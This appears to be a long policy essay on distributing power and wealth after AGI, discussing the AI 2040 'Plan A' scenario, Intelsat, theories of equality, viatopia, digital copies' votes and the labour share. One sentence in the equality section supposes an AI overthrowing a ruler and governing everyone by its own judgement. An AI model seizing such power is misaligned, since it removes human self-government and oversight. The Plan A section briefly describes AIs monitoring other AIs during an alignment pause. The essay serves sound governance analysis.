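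The argument works better if the aim is for every moral view to have an advocate. If one person in a million holds a view, a single ruler almost certainly doesn't hold it. Among 100 million people chosen at random, about 100 would, which is enough to write books and start a party. Including the rest of humanity would raise their number to 8,000 without adding a new view.

The moral variety of a coalition can depend more on where its people come from than on how many there are. The citizens of a few rich democracies aren't a random sample of humanity. Some views that are common in rural Ethiopia may have almost no supporters among them, and adding another 100 million Americans wouldn't change that. If 1 percent of humanity holds a view, a thousand people drawn by lot from the whole world would almost certainly include someone who holds it.

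The claim is weakest if a vote mainly protects the person who has it, because the coalition would then leave 7.3 billion people unprotected, ten times as many as it included. The Congo's history is a fair test of both steps. Leopold II ruled it without answering to anyone until 1908, when the Belgian state took over and parliament became responsible for it. The worst abuses of the rubber trade ended, so replacing one ruler with a democracy mattered a great deal. But the Congolese had no vote in Belgium, and the colonial government kept forcing them to grow cotton and build roads for decades.

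### Intelsat and shares for sale

Forethought cites Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, as a precedent for temporary rules. Its 1964 interim agreement gave the American member, the company Comsat, 61 percent of the votes. Permanent rules replaced the agreement in 1973, later than the members had planned, and capped each member at 40 percent of the votes on the board, however much it had invested.

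The United States gave up its majority when the time came, but it needed the other members. A telephone call by satellite requires a ground station at each end, so Comsat couldn't sell the service without foreign partners, and European countries were starting to develop their own satellites. A coalition with a decisive strategic advantage wouldn't need other countries, and its largest member might not need the rest of the coalition. An expiry date restrains only governments that would lose something by ignoring it. Dividing the keys to the AGI among the members from the start, so that none of them could run it alone, would be one way to give them something to lose.

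Intelsat also did not include the whole world in its early years. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival, Intersputnik, with its allies in 1971. Rival satellite networks can coexist without much harm, but two blocs have much more reason to fight if each expects the other to build superintelligence.

Nick Bostrom proposes a looser arrangement in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would build AGI under the laws of their host countries, and investors anywhere in the world, including foreign governments, could buy shares in them. Because stock markets and company law already exist, this would require far fewer new institutions than an international project, which makes it more practical if AGI arrives soon. A foreign government that owned a large stake in an American AI company would also have less reason to sabotage the company.

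Even if the sale were open to everyone, many people couldn't afford shares. The poorest half of the world's people own about 2 percent of its wealth, according to the *World Inequality Report 2022*. If people bought AI shares in proportion to their wealth, that half would own about 2 percent of the shares. Foreign shareholders would also depend on the host government to respect their property. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, so a country on bad terms with Washington might not be able to count on its dividends. The proposal is better at giving many countries an interest in the project's success than at giving their citizens equal gains or a say.

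### Plan A

The most detailed plan for a negotiated order is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Its six authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommend a policy called Plan A and predict year by year what would follow. Their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

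China has good reasons to accept such a deal. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, points out in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. But the United States would have to accept inspection too. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explains that his team also sketched what would happen under other policies, such as continuing to race or sabotaging Chinese projects. In those sketches, the talks fail because the United States won't let China check whether it is keeping its word.

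The plan assumes that both sides will cheat as hard as they can. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments would order them to sell only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to the factories. They would trace existing chips through sales records, and find the big data centres easily because each uses as much electricity as a power station produces. All the chips found would go into licensed data centres that the other side could audit. Kokotajlo thinks the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add at most about 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Eventually, the chips would carry software that lets either government stop them at any time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

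The team estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. At the end of 2025, 1.5 percent of all AI chips in operation was equivalent to about 240,000 H100s, or roughly one very large data centre. One country's hidden share would be smaller. The team calculates that a secret project with so little hardware would need more than ten years to reach a decisive strategic advantage, while the open projects kept improving.

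With the chips monitored, both countries would limit how capable AI may become, and raise the limit together and by the same amount. Existing companies would keep training models and selling them worldwide. They would have to publish how they trained the models, though customers' conversations would stay private. Competitors could therefore catch up, and in the scenario dozens of companies in various countries reach the frontier. Kokotajlo compares the result to food with an ingredient label. If people can see what values a company has put into its AI and can easily switch to another, the company will find it hard to swing an election through its chatbots.

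Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and let the others verify the results, without a world regulator. The plan is therefore meant to prevent the situation Forethought is preparing for, in which one project has power over the whole world.

The slowdown would also create a danger. Compute would keep growing, so if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much hardware. Under the proposed remedy, "mutually assured compute destruction", each side could switch off the other's new data centres remotely, or would build its own where the other could easily destroy them without killing anyone. American data centres might go to Mongolia, on China's border, and Chinese ones to Canada.

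### When growth itself is a threat

Even without superintelligence, one country could come to dominate the other by growing faster. In Astral Codex Ten's example, the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent. The American economy therefore multiplies by 2.5 each year and the Chinese by 2, so the ratio between them rises by 25 percent a year. If they started out equal, the American economy would be more than nine times the size of the Chinese after ten years.

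| Faster economy's yearly growth | Slower economy's yearly growth | Size ratio after 5 years | Size ratio after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 15% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 80% | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 150% | 100% | 3.1 | 9.3 |

At today's growth rates, a government that falls behind has decades to adjust. At the rates in the last row, it would face a rival three times its size within five years, and might attack while it still could.

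Plan A would allow AI-driven industry only in special economic zones that all parties monitor, which would also help inspectors spot anyone making biological weapons. Nations would limit their growth to one doubling a year by capping compute use and letting companies trade permits for it. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* reports that the scenario still has the economy growing by 50 percent in 2032. Critics dispute the assumptions behind that growth, including how quickly businesses would adopt the technology.

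A cap on growth helps only if the slower country can reach it. If two economies started at the same size, and the leader's doubled every year while its rival's grew by 80 percent, the leader's would be almost three times as large after ten years. The parties would have to slow the leader further or help the other catch up. A common growth rate would also preserve the inequality between countries. If everyone grew at the cap, a country with one-fiftieth of American income per person would still have one-fiftieth a decade later, though both would be about a thousand times richer.

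### A dividend tied to compute

By 2036 or 2037 in the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. Everybody receives a citizen's dividend, which the government funds by auctioning automation permits, according to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. The payment rises with compute production, so it avoids the weakness of a basic income that a legislature sets in dollars and then fails to update.

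Astral Codex Ten gives its size as $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The description of *Buying Into the Singularity*, a podcast with two of the scenario's authors, mentions $1 million a year, rising to $10 million by 2040.

These amounts can't be in ordinary dollars. The payment would grow 64-fold between 2033 and 2035, while an economy that doubles every year would grow fourfold. Paying $1.6 million to each of 340 million Americans would take $544 trillion, about 18 times what the country now produces in a year. Astral Codex Ten says that the amounts allow for extreme deflation, because machines would make most goods very cheap. The figures therefore describe how much the dividend would buy, and are little guide to what share of the economy would go to ordinary people.

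A footnote in the scenario, quoted by a reader under the AI Futures Project's announcement, gives a less confusing figure. In the scenario's economic model, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or 70 percent a year on average. Today's output of roughly $14,000 a person would become $2.8 million. According to the footnote, the average person's real wealth also rises about 200-fold, partly because of the dividend. But an average can rise that much even if most of the gain goes to a few owners. How equal this world would be depends on how much of the permit revenue the government pays out, and on who owns everything else.

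### Giving AI the last word on security

In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, both countries stop raising the limit. Enormous numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. If they can't solve the problem, the pause can continue for as long as necessary.

In the scenario, they succeed, and around 2040 governments hand AI what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. AI would control nuclear weapons and anything else that a person could use to start a war or seize power. Humans would keep the "policy layer". An American president could still decide about taxes and schools, but the AI would refuse to help him attempt a coup or launch a nuclear strike for no reason. The argument for this is that, once AI is reliably aligned, the remaining risk of war or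 a broken treaty comes from people.

This is a guardian like those that supporters of central management propose, but two rival governments that disagree about what makes a government legitimate would have to agree on its instructions. The Chinese leader would keep everyday control of China, just as the president would in the United States. An AI that prevents coups would protect an elected president from his generals, but it might also protect an unelected leader from a popular uprising. China's rulers would presumably refuse a deal that let the AI stand aside while protesters overthrew them, and a deal that kept them in power permanently would be lock-in for more than a billion people.

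In the scenario, AI develops into superintelligence soon after the handover, though according to Astral Codex Ten this could wait until 2100 if the AIs advised more caution. Superintelligence would then help people settle other solar systems and galaxies, and an auction would decide who gets how many. Somebody would have to enforce these property rights across enormous distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* takes up a suggestion from the scenario that they could be enforced through requirements on every colonising spacecraft.

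### Could the two sides enforce it?

*Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects and says the team's intuitions differed during the writing. But better algorithms may be a bigger problem than hidden chips. A critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* expects researchers to find a learning method so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman AI. Inspecting large data centres would then be useless, and Plan A would make things worse by requiring companies to publish their research. The critic would rather punish people for spreading such knowledge.

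The authors reply that Plan A does try to slow the improvement of algorithms, and that censorship would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Another participant adds that if the two governments kept such a method to themselves, each could run a superintelligence without the other knowing. This is a strong argument against secrecy, but it doesn't show that the treaty could keep working. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, no agreement could work without trust.

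That is one reason the authors want to finish within a decade or two. Another is that arms agreements tend not to last. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades until Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the last one expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after less than three years. A plan that needs ten years of cooperation is more realistic than one that needs fifty, though it gives people less time to solve alignment.

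Astral Codex Ten rejects the objection that tracking every advanced chip would require a surveillance state. It argues that the rules apply to factories, large buyers and data centres, and are no more sinister than the long-standing regulation of eggs or milk. That seems right as long as dangerous AI needs a data centre. If a home computer were enough, enforcing the same limit would mean searching people's homes.

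### A government that makes only good choices

The scenario assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they normally would and try to exploit the United States when it suits them. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the scenario to a fairy tale in which leaders put aside politics, personal interest and greed.

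The authors don't expect Plan A to happen either. Friedman reports that they individually put its chance at 3 to 15 percent, and 80,000 Hours gives 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it. The authors also estimate a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. If the chance of adoption is 10 percent, the chance that governments adopt the agreement and it avoids both outcomes for a decade is about 5 percent. Even under Plan A, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent risk of total catastrophe.

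Kokotajlo replies that governments will probably muddle through, but will do better if somebody has planned in detail. He compares the deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries distrusted each other, and the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project, but hundreds of officials still coordinated every day because they needed to win the same war. The comparison shows that states can cooperate without trust, but the alliance depended heavily on a common enemy and broke down soon after Germany's defeat.

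He has since made the plan less dependent on a grand bargain, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules. Since Chinese companies build largely on American advances, slowing American research would slow them too. But a president who did this would have to persuade voters that China wouldn't use the time to overtake the United States, as supporters of export controls fear it would.

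A reader of the announcement doubts that a government would leave superintelligence to private companies if it really believed the technology was coming and was as dangerous as the authors say. The government could take the companies over, and angry voters might reward it for doing so. The dozens of independent companies that spread power in Plan A would then become two national projects. The treaty might survive, but citizens would lose much of the competition that protects them from their own government.

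### Two powers and everyone else

In Plan A, the United States and China settle the terms, and other countries join as observers without a real vote. The observers get data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI. 80,000 Hours says the agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. This would give places like Taiwan and the Netherlands some bargaining power, because their factories and machines are hard to replace, but most countries have nothing comparable to withhold.

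One can defend this as necessary to get any deal. Two governments can agree more quickly than 190, and the race continues while they negotiate. The United States and China also contain more than a fifth of humanity, over twice as many people as the coalition of seven democracies above. But Chinese citizens can't vote their government out, so by a democratic standard the number of people with a say is closer to 340 million.

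Forethought and the AI Futures Project disagree most sharply about China. Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian governments formal power over a project that might one day rule the world, and would instead offer them benefits and assurances. The AI Futures Project's Plan A treats China as an equal partner because a deal without it wouldn't stop the race. Forethought's coalition of democracies would ask China to trust promises from countries that could soon disarm it, while Plan A would give a one-party state a permanent veto over advanced AI. If one project could gain a decisive lead within months, China would have little reason to believe any promise, which would strengthen the case for enforced parity.

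Plan A is fairly egalitarian about living standards and about companies' access to AI, but much less so in the very long run. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that people's wealth before AGI determines who permanently owns the resources of space. Some people buy up other people's galaxies, and the rest form an underclass that is rich by 2026 standards but can never catch up. The essay's author would still be grateful for this future and considers it better than at least 95 percent of the outcomes they expect.

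The objection holds even if nobody is poor. A family could have a fine house, excellent medical care and a dividend of millions, and its descendants would still have no way to acquire what the descendants of a 2026 billionaire own. Equal shares at the start wouldn't prevent this if people could sell them, as Russians sold their vouchers in the 1990s. Governments could ban the sale of shares in space, as Congress banned the sale of shares in Alaska Native corporations, or lease galaxies for a limited time and pay everyone an equal part of the rent. They would have to decide this before the auction, because owners with permanent titles and superintelligent lawyers would be very hard to persuade afterwards.

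## Does equality still matter when everyone is rich?

If AGI made the world so productive that the poorest person had what a million dollars would buy today, nobody would go hungry or die for lack of a doctor. The most common arguments for redistribution would then no longer apply. Philosophers disagree about whether inequality is bad in itself or only because of its effects, and in a world this rich the answer would make a large practical difference.

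Two versions of this world help distinguish their theories. In the ruled world, one man owns nearly everything, makes all the laws and gives everybody else $2 million. In the free world, citizens elect their government, the poorest own $1 million and the richest owns $1 trillion.

### What the main theories imply

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it wouldn't matter that some had more. He imagined ten people who each need five units of something to survive, when only forty units exist. If the units were divided equally, all ten people would die, but eight could survive if they got five each.

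Everyone in both worlds plausibly has enough money, so Frankfurt's view gives no reason to prefer the free world or to tax its trillionaire. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *On Inequality*, explains that Frankfurt distinguished having less than other people from not being respected by them. The other world's ruler may well be disrespecting his subjects if he ignores what they think, so they could still have a complaint, but it wouldn't be about their share of the money.

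In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) sets out a "Priority View", on which helping people matters more the worse off they are. He compares being badly off to being high on a mountain, where people find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone is lower down. Likewise, on this view, a person's claim to help depends on how badly off they are, not on whether anyone else is better off.

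Unlike Frankfurt's view, the Priority View has no cut-off. A given benefit still matters more if it goes to a millionaire than if it goes to a billionaire, so there is some reason to tax the trillionaire if the money would do the poorest any good. But someone who holds the Priority View might prefer the ruled world, where the poorest have twice as much, unless living under a ruler makes their lives worse in some other way. It might do so by making them servile or too deferential, which Parfit notes we may think is bad even if they don't mind.

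Other philosophers, whom Parfit calls telic egalitarians, think inequality is bad in itself. Parfit named the levelling-down objection to this view. If a disaster destroyed everything above each person's first million dollars, many people would lose and nobody would gain, yet a telic egalitarian has to say that the world had become better in one way. Parfit's harsher example is blinding everyone who can see, without helping the blind. Some egalitarians reply that such changes would still be worse overall. Parfit (2012) answers that a moral theory can reach the right overall verdict and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better.

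One can avoid the objection by holding that inequality is unjust only when somebody does wrong by causing or maintaining it. Parfit tests this view with a "Divided World" whose two halves don't know of each other. In one version, half the people are at a level of 100 and the other half at 200, while in another everyone is at 140. A telic egalitarian has a reason to prefer the second version, but someone concerned only with wrongdoing has no such reason, because nobody caused the gap. This could become a practical question if people settle distant stars and some colonies do far better than others they never meet.

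The levelling-down objection is weaker against equality of power. If a ruler loses the ability to imprison his subjects, the subjects benefit. The objection still applies if no other person gains power, as when an AI overthrows the ruler and then governs everyone by its own judgement. People would then be equal in power only because none of them had any.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed the difference principle, which permits economic inequality only if it benefits the worst-off group as much as possible. It favours a society where the poorest have $1.1 million and the richest $1 trillion over one where the poorest have $1 million and the richest $5 million. Today, people usually defend large fortunes on these grounds by saying that high rewards encourage talented people to work and invest. That defence might fail after AGI if the machines would produce just as much under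 broader ownership. The trillionaire's fortune would then do nothing for the poorest, and the difference principle would rule it out even though nobody was poor.

Rawls also put equal basic liberties, including political ones, ahead of the difference principle. He held that a reasonably prosperous society may not trade them for more wealth. He would therefore reject the ruled world whether its subjects received $2 million or $200 million.

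The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in *What Is the Point of Equality?* that equality is mainly a relationship between people. Equals accept that they have to justify their actions to each other, and they "do not live at the mercy of others' wills". Her view excludes the ruled world, however kind its ruler, because "private satisfactions cannot make up for public oppression". Anderson requires equal votes, but she requires only enough of most other goods for each person to stand as an equal in society. She could accept the free world's trillionaire if the money couldn't buy power over other people.

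Anderson also cares about why people receive money. To criticize theories that would have the state compensate people for bad luck, she imagines the letters a "State Equality Board" might send with its cheques. In one, the board tells people without marketable talents that others don't value what little they can offer, so they will be allowed a share of what productive people have made. After AGI, the board could send that letter to nearly everyone. A citizen's dividend avoids the insult if people receive it as co-owners, but people in the ruled world receive their $2 million as a gift.

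Part of Anderson's theory applies poorly to a world without jobs. She thinks equals are entitled to fair value for their labour and to recognition for what they contribute to production, but neither means much when nobody needs human work. Equality would have to depend more on voting and public life. Her theory would also have to address an AI ruler, under whom no person is at the mercy of another. She has grounds to object to such a ruler, because she wants citizens to govern themselves through open discussion.

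### Goods that stay scarce

Even someone who accepts only Frankfurt's or Parfit's view has practical reasons to limit inequality. Some goods, such as beachfront land, stay scarce however rich people become. The world has roughly 356,000 kilometres of coastline by the CIA's count, or about 4.5 centimetres for each of 8 billion people. If everyone became a thousand times richer overnight, a beach house would cost about a thousand times as much, and the same people would live there.

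Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* predicts that land on Earth and authentic old objects would soar in value as humanity spread through space, but doesn't describe unequal ownership of such prestige goods as especially harmful. That seems right for Roman vases, but a person who owns all the land around a town can decide who lives there, who opens a newspaper and where people may hold a meeting.

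Status is scarce because it is relative. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) surveyed 257 people at Harvard's school of public health, and about half would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Respondents cared much less about whether their holidays were longer than other people's. Making everyone richer can't give everyone a high relative income, so some of the benefit would cancel out. Equal incomes would make money less useful for ranking people, but they wouldn't produce equal status, since people would still compete over looks, fame and skill at chess.

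Political influence is scarce too, since one side can gain power in an election only if the other loses it. If the free world's trillionaire spent 0.1 percent of the fortune on a campaign, a million of the poorest citizens would each have to give the same fraction to match it. A sufficientarian, who cares only that everyone has enough, could object to this if having enough includes having some say in government. A limit on campaign spending might fix this, but the trillionaire could also buy the AI systems that voters use for advice. Limiting the fortune itself would be cruder but harder to get around.

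Space looks abundant. The galaxy has about 400 billion stars, or 50 for each person alive. But people's wants may grow with what they own, and then even one person could use up the whole supply. Forethought gives the examples of someone who collects galaxies, someone who wants more and more shrines to their own image, and someone who wants more galaxy-sized art than a rival has.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, point out that the first space settlers might claim essentially all the resources humanity will ever be able to reach. If whoever arrives first can keep what they find, a few people could end up with nearly all of it. Dividing the resources equally might also go badly if people could hardly trade their shares, because many stars would go to people who had no use for them, wasted them or used them to do harm.

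Astral Codex Ten describes a future in which rich people rule separate worlds as immortal "god-kings" and compete for subjects by offering good living conditions. The subjects would mostly live among neighbours as rich as themselves and never meet their king. Frankfurt and Parfit would have little to object to if life there was good. Anderson would still object to the king's power, though somewhat less if his subjects could easily leave. To leave, they would need a ship he didn't control and another world that would admit them.

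### Many moral views and trade between them

People who don't value equality may still want to spread power because they don't know which moral views are correct. This is the argument of *Convergence and Compromise*, by William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, and his colleague Fin Moorhouse. A single ruler would shape the future by one set of values, which could be badly wrong. If many people with different values hold power, it is more likely that at least some of them are right, and those who are can bargain with the rest.

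One objection is that a ruler with a superintelligent adviser would work out the correct values. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed something like this. The essay replies that people agree as much as they do today partly because health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, and partly because they have done very little moral reflection. More reflection could lead them to very different values, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. Even a ruler who found the correct values might not like them enough to act on them.

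If many people hold power, trade could satisfy several moral views at once. In an example from Forethought, a multimillionaire badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because their owners care about them less than he does. Moral trades could work the same way. Suppose most people want a pleasant society of a familiar kind, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. If the majority kept the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, each side would get nearly everything it wanted.

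Groups can also gain by building something together. Suppose one group values only bliss and another only wisdom, and each controls half the world's resources. If they go their own ways, each achieves 50 percent of what it could with everything. If they create a society whose members are both blissful and wise, each might achieve 90 percent. (The 90 is invented, but the gain is real whenever the figure is above 50.)

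Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a related reason for spreading power fairly widely. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose 1,000 people have $1 each, and each values a dollar spent on ending factory farming at one cent. None would pay alone. But if they all agree to pay, each gives up $1 and gets something they value at $10. A single owner of all $1,000 with the same preferences would also get only $10 of value from spending it, so they would keep the money.

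These arguments favour wide ownership more than equal ownership. The coin collector doesn't need as much money as everyone else put together, and a minority with 1 percent of the resources might be able to buy most of what it cares about. But the minority needs secure property and the freedom to use it. Equal votes alone wouldn't guarantee this, because a majority could ban something it mildly dislikes even if a minority treasures it.

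Trade also works poorly when several groups want unlimited amounts of the same resources for incompatible purposes. If one group wants to fill the universe with temples to one god and another wants temples to a different god, every star one group gets is unavailable to the other. They might gain less from bargaining with each other than either would from bargaining with environmentalists, even though the two groups' beliefs seem more alike.

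Threats are a more serious problem. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture vast numbers of them unless a person who does care hands over some resources. If that person complies, the resources go to purposes they don't value, and if they refuse, the animals may suffer. Spreading power would let more people make such threats, which is an argument for some central enforcement. Forethought concedes that it hasn't studied threats closely. It also warns that if suffering counts for much more than happiness, carrying out even a few threats could destroy most of the future's value.

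### Viatopia

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that, although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he suggests aiming for a good intermediate state, which he calls viatopia. A society could put itself in a good position to reach an excellent future without first deciding what that future should be, just as a teenager can get an education that keeps many careers open before choosing one.

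His exact definition of a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go, judged from today. Nobody could measure that, but he also lists things that would help a society pursue almost any goal, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He calls these "societal primary goods", after Rawls's term for things every rational person wants. A viatopia would also keep a wide variety of futures possible and give people the means and motivation to reflect on their values.

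MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which picks a final goal now, and with "protopianism", which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. Utopians' ideal societies usually look terrible to later generations. Protopianism gives little guidance when superintelligence creates many urgent problems at once, and it may favour quick gains over keeping options open.

Viatopia gives people a reason not to settle permanently who owns what. An irreversible division of the stars would make today's ideas about fairness permanent, along with today's mistakes. Temporary leases would let people revise the division if they learned, for example, that digital minds have claims of their own or that some kinds of inequality do more damage than expected.

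However, somebody has to run things in the meantime. If there are no rules, the fastest claimants will take everything, and that could become the final distribution. Rules strong enough to stop them will give power to whoever enforces them. MacAskill wants viatopia to be stable enough that people can't easily overturn it, but that stability could also make it permanent. A reader of the essay suggests that society should only ever give provisional answers about how to live.

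Waiting can also make agreement harder. Forethought notes that if people bargained now, a modest amount of ordinary goods would give many of them most of what they want. Once they are very rich, they may want ever more of everything, and no bargain could satisfy them all. It might therefore be wise to agree early on minimum shares and protections for minorities, while leaving most of space unassigned.

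The definition of viatopia doesn't include equality. Rule by one person who was sure to reflect carefully and act well could qualify, at least on moral views that ignore how that person came to power. MacAskill treats Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia" as another possible version, in which many communities try different ways of life, people are free to leave, and nobody can impose their own vision on the rest. Meta-utopia fits the case for moral diversity much better than a single ruler does, and it wouldn't require people to be equally rich.

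### Equal shares when people can be copied

Dividing things equally requires deciding whom to count, which would become hard if computers could run digital people. Imagine two groups of 100 people who share $200 million a year, so everyone gets $1 million. Ten people in the second group then each make 90 digital copies of themselves, so that group grows to 1,000 while the first stays at 100. If everyone counts equally, including the copies, the second group's share of votes and income rises from 50 percent to 91 percent.

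| Rule | Growing group's share | Yearly income in the group without copies | Yearly income in the growing group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per head | 91% | $182,000 | $182,000 |
| Fixed share for each group | 50% | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Copies split their original's share | 50% | $1 million | $1 million for people who made no copies, $11,000 for the ten originals and their copies |

Equal shares per head treat a copy as a full person, which seems right if it can think and suffer as its original does. But the ten people who copied themselves started with 5 percent of the votes and now control 83 percent together with their copies. Parents of large families also add voters, but it takes them about 18 years and their children often disagree with them, whereas copies would start with the same opinions as their originals.

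The loss of income is easier to fix than the loss of votes. If the copies' work made total income 5.5 times as large, equal shares would give everyone $1 million again. But economic growth can't restore a group's share of the vote from 9 percent to 50 percent.

Giving each group a fixed share protects the group without copies. But within the growing group, 90 people who never copied themselves lose nine-tenths of their income because ten others did. The rule also depends on how people are initially grouped, which may have little to do with what they want or believe.

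Under an inheritance rule, the people who make copies bear the cost. But copies don't choose to exist, and if someone with $1 million a year made 90 of them, each would have about $11,000 a year and one ninety-first of a vote, while others in the society had $1 million. Anderson could hardly accept that fraction of a vote for a competent adult citizen. A government could require people to guarantee each copy at least $50,000 a year, so that someone with $1 million could make 19 copies and keep $50,000. Astral Codex Ten argues that any basic income would need some limit of this kind, because it would be unfair for one person to create a million children and make everyone else pay for them.

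Combining rules would be easier than finding one that handled both money and votes. Income could follow the inheritance rule, with a guaranteed minimum, while every adult had one vote and the law limited how quickly anyone could create new voters. A group that grows 1 percent a year faster than its neighbours takes about 230 years to become ten times as large relative to them, but one that doubles every month takes less than four months. Another option is to require majorities among both biological and digital citizens for major laws, though this would favour existing rules.

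Denying votes to digital people would avoid the problem only by ignoring their claims. Moorhouse and MacAskill see two possible moral catastrophes. People might own digital beings as they own software today, or they might give them full rights and soon find that digital voters control nearly everything. The second outcome is a catastrophe only if human values are distinctively important.

### What facts could settle

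Economists could find out whether large fortunes still encourage useful investment once AI does most of the work. If they don't, people who accept the difference principle should want much more redistribution, even among millionaires. Political scientists could compare countries with strict and loose limits on campaign spending to see how well these limits stop rich people from buying influence. If they work well, Anderson's view gives less reason to break up fortunes.

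Researchers could also test how far moral views converge by giving people with different starting beliefs the same facts and months of good advice. Strong convergence would weaken the case for keeping power spread among many holders, though people might still agree on something false. If digital copies of people ever exist, researchers will be able to measure fairly easily how quickly the copies' opinions diverge. Copies that still voted identically after ten years would give their originals far more power than copies that soon disagreed.

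Evidence could not settle other parts of the dispute. Suppose everyone knew for certain that the ruler of the ruled world would stay kind forever, and that his subjects would be healthier, richer and happier than free people. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go, and doesn't count subjection itself as a harm, would have no objection left. Anderson would still object, because the subjects would have no right to a say in how they lived.

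## Would wealth concentrate if human labour lost its value?

Income is much more equal than wealth because of wages. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports a US Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If wages disappeared and ownership stayed the same, incomes would become about as unequal as wealth, and probably more so. How far this would go depends on how completely machines can replace workers and on what the owners then do with their money.

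### How the labour share could fall

A standard formula for production turns capital (K) and labour (L) into output (Y):

Y = (0.4K^ρ + 0.6L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) describes how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − ρ). When wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 20 percent more machines per worker if the elasticity is 2, and about 5 percent more if it is 0.5.

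Suppose an economy with one unit of capital and one of labour produces one unit of output, and workers receive 60 percent of it. Capital then grows a hundredfold while labour stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (machines need workers) | 1.7 times as high | 2.7 times as high | 99% |
| 2 (machines replace workers easily) | 21 times as high | 4.6 times as high | 13% |
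| Infinite (machines replace workers perfectly) | 41 times as high | Unchanged | 1.5% |

In the first row, extra machines are nearly useless without people to run them, so almost all the income goes to workers. In the second, the wage more than quadruples, but output grows so much faster that the workers' share still collapses. A falling labour share therefore makes workers poorer relative to owners, but not necessarily poorer in absolute terms.

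The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next unless wars or heavy redistribution interrupt it. Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, think that he was wrong about the past, because machines have needed workers, but that AI will eventually make him right. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. The share of income going to capital in rich countries has also stayed between 20 and 40 percent, although the stock of machines has grown enormously.

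Wages can also rise when machines take over part of a job. Suppose a medical visit needs an hour of diagnosis and an hour of nursing, so 100 people doing both can handle 50 visits an hour. If software can diagnose for almost nothing, all 100 can work as nurses and handle 100 visits an hour, so each person's work is worth twice as much. But if a robot can later nurse just as well for $5 an hour, few patients will pay a person more than that. Wages could therefore rise for years and then collapse when machines can do the last task.

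*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024), models wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. Machines take over increasingly complex tasks, while new capital makes people more productive at the tasks they still do. If enough harder tasks always remain, wages may rise forever. If people can only do tasks up to a certain complexity, and machines reach that limit, wages collapse. Wages can fall earlier if automation pushes workers into the remaining tasks faster than the economy builds capital for them to use.

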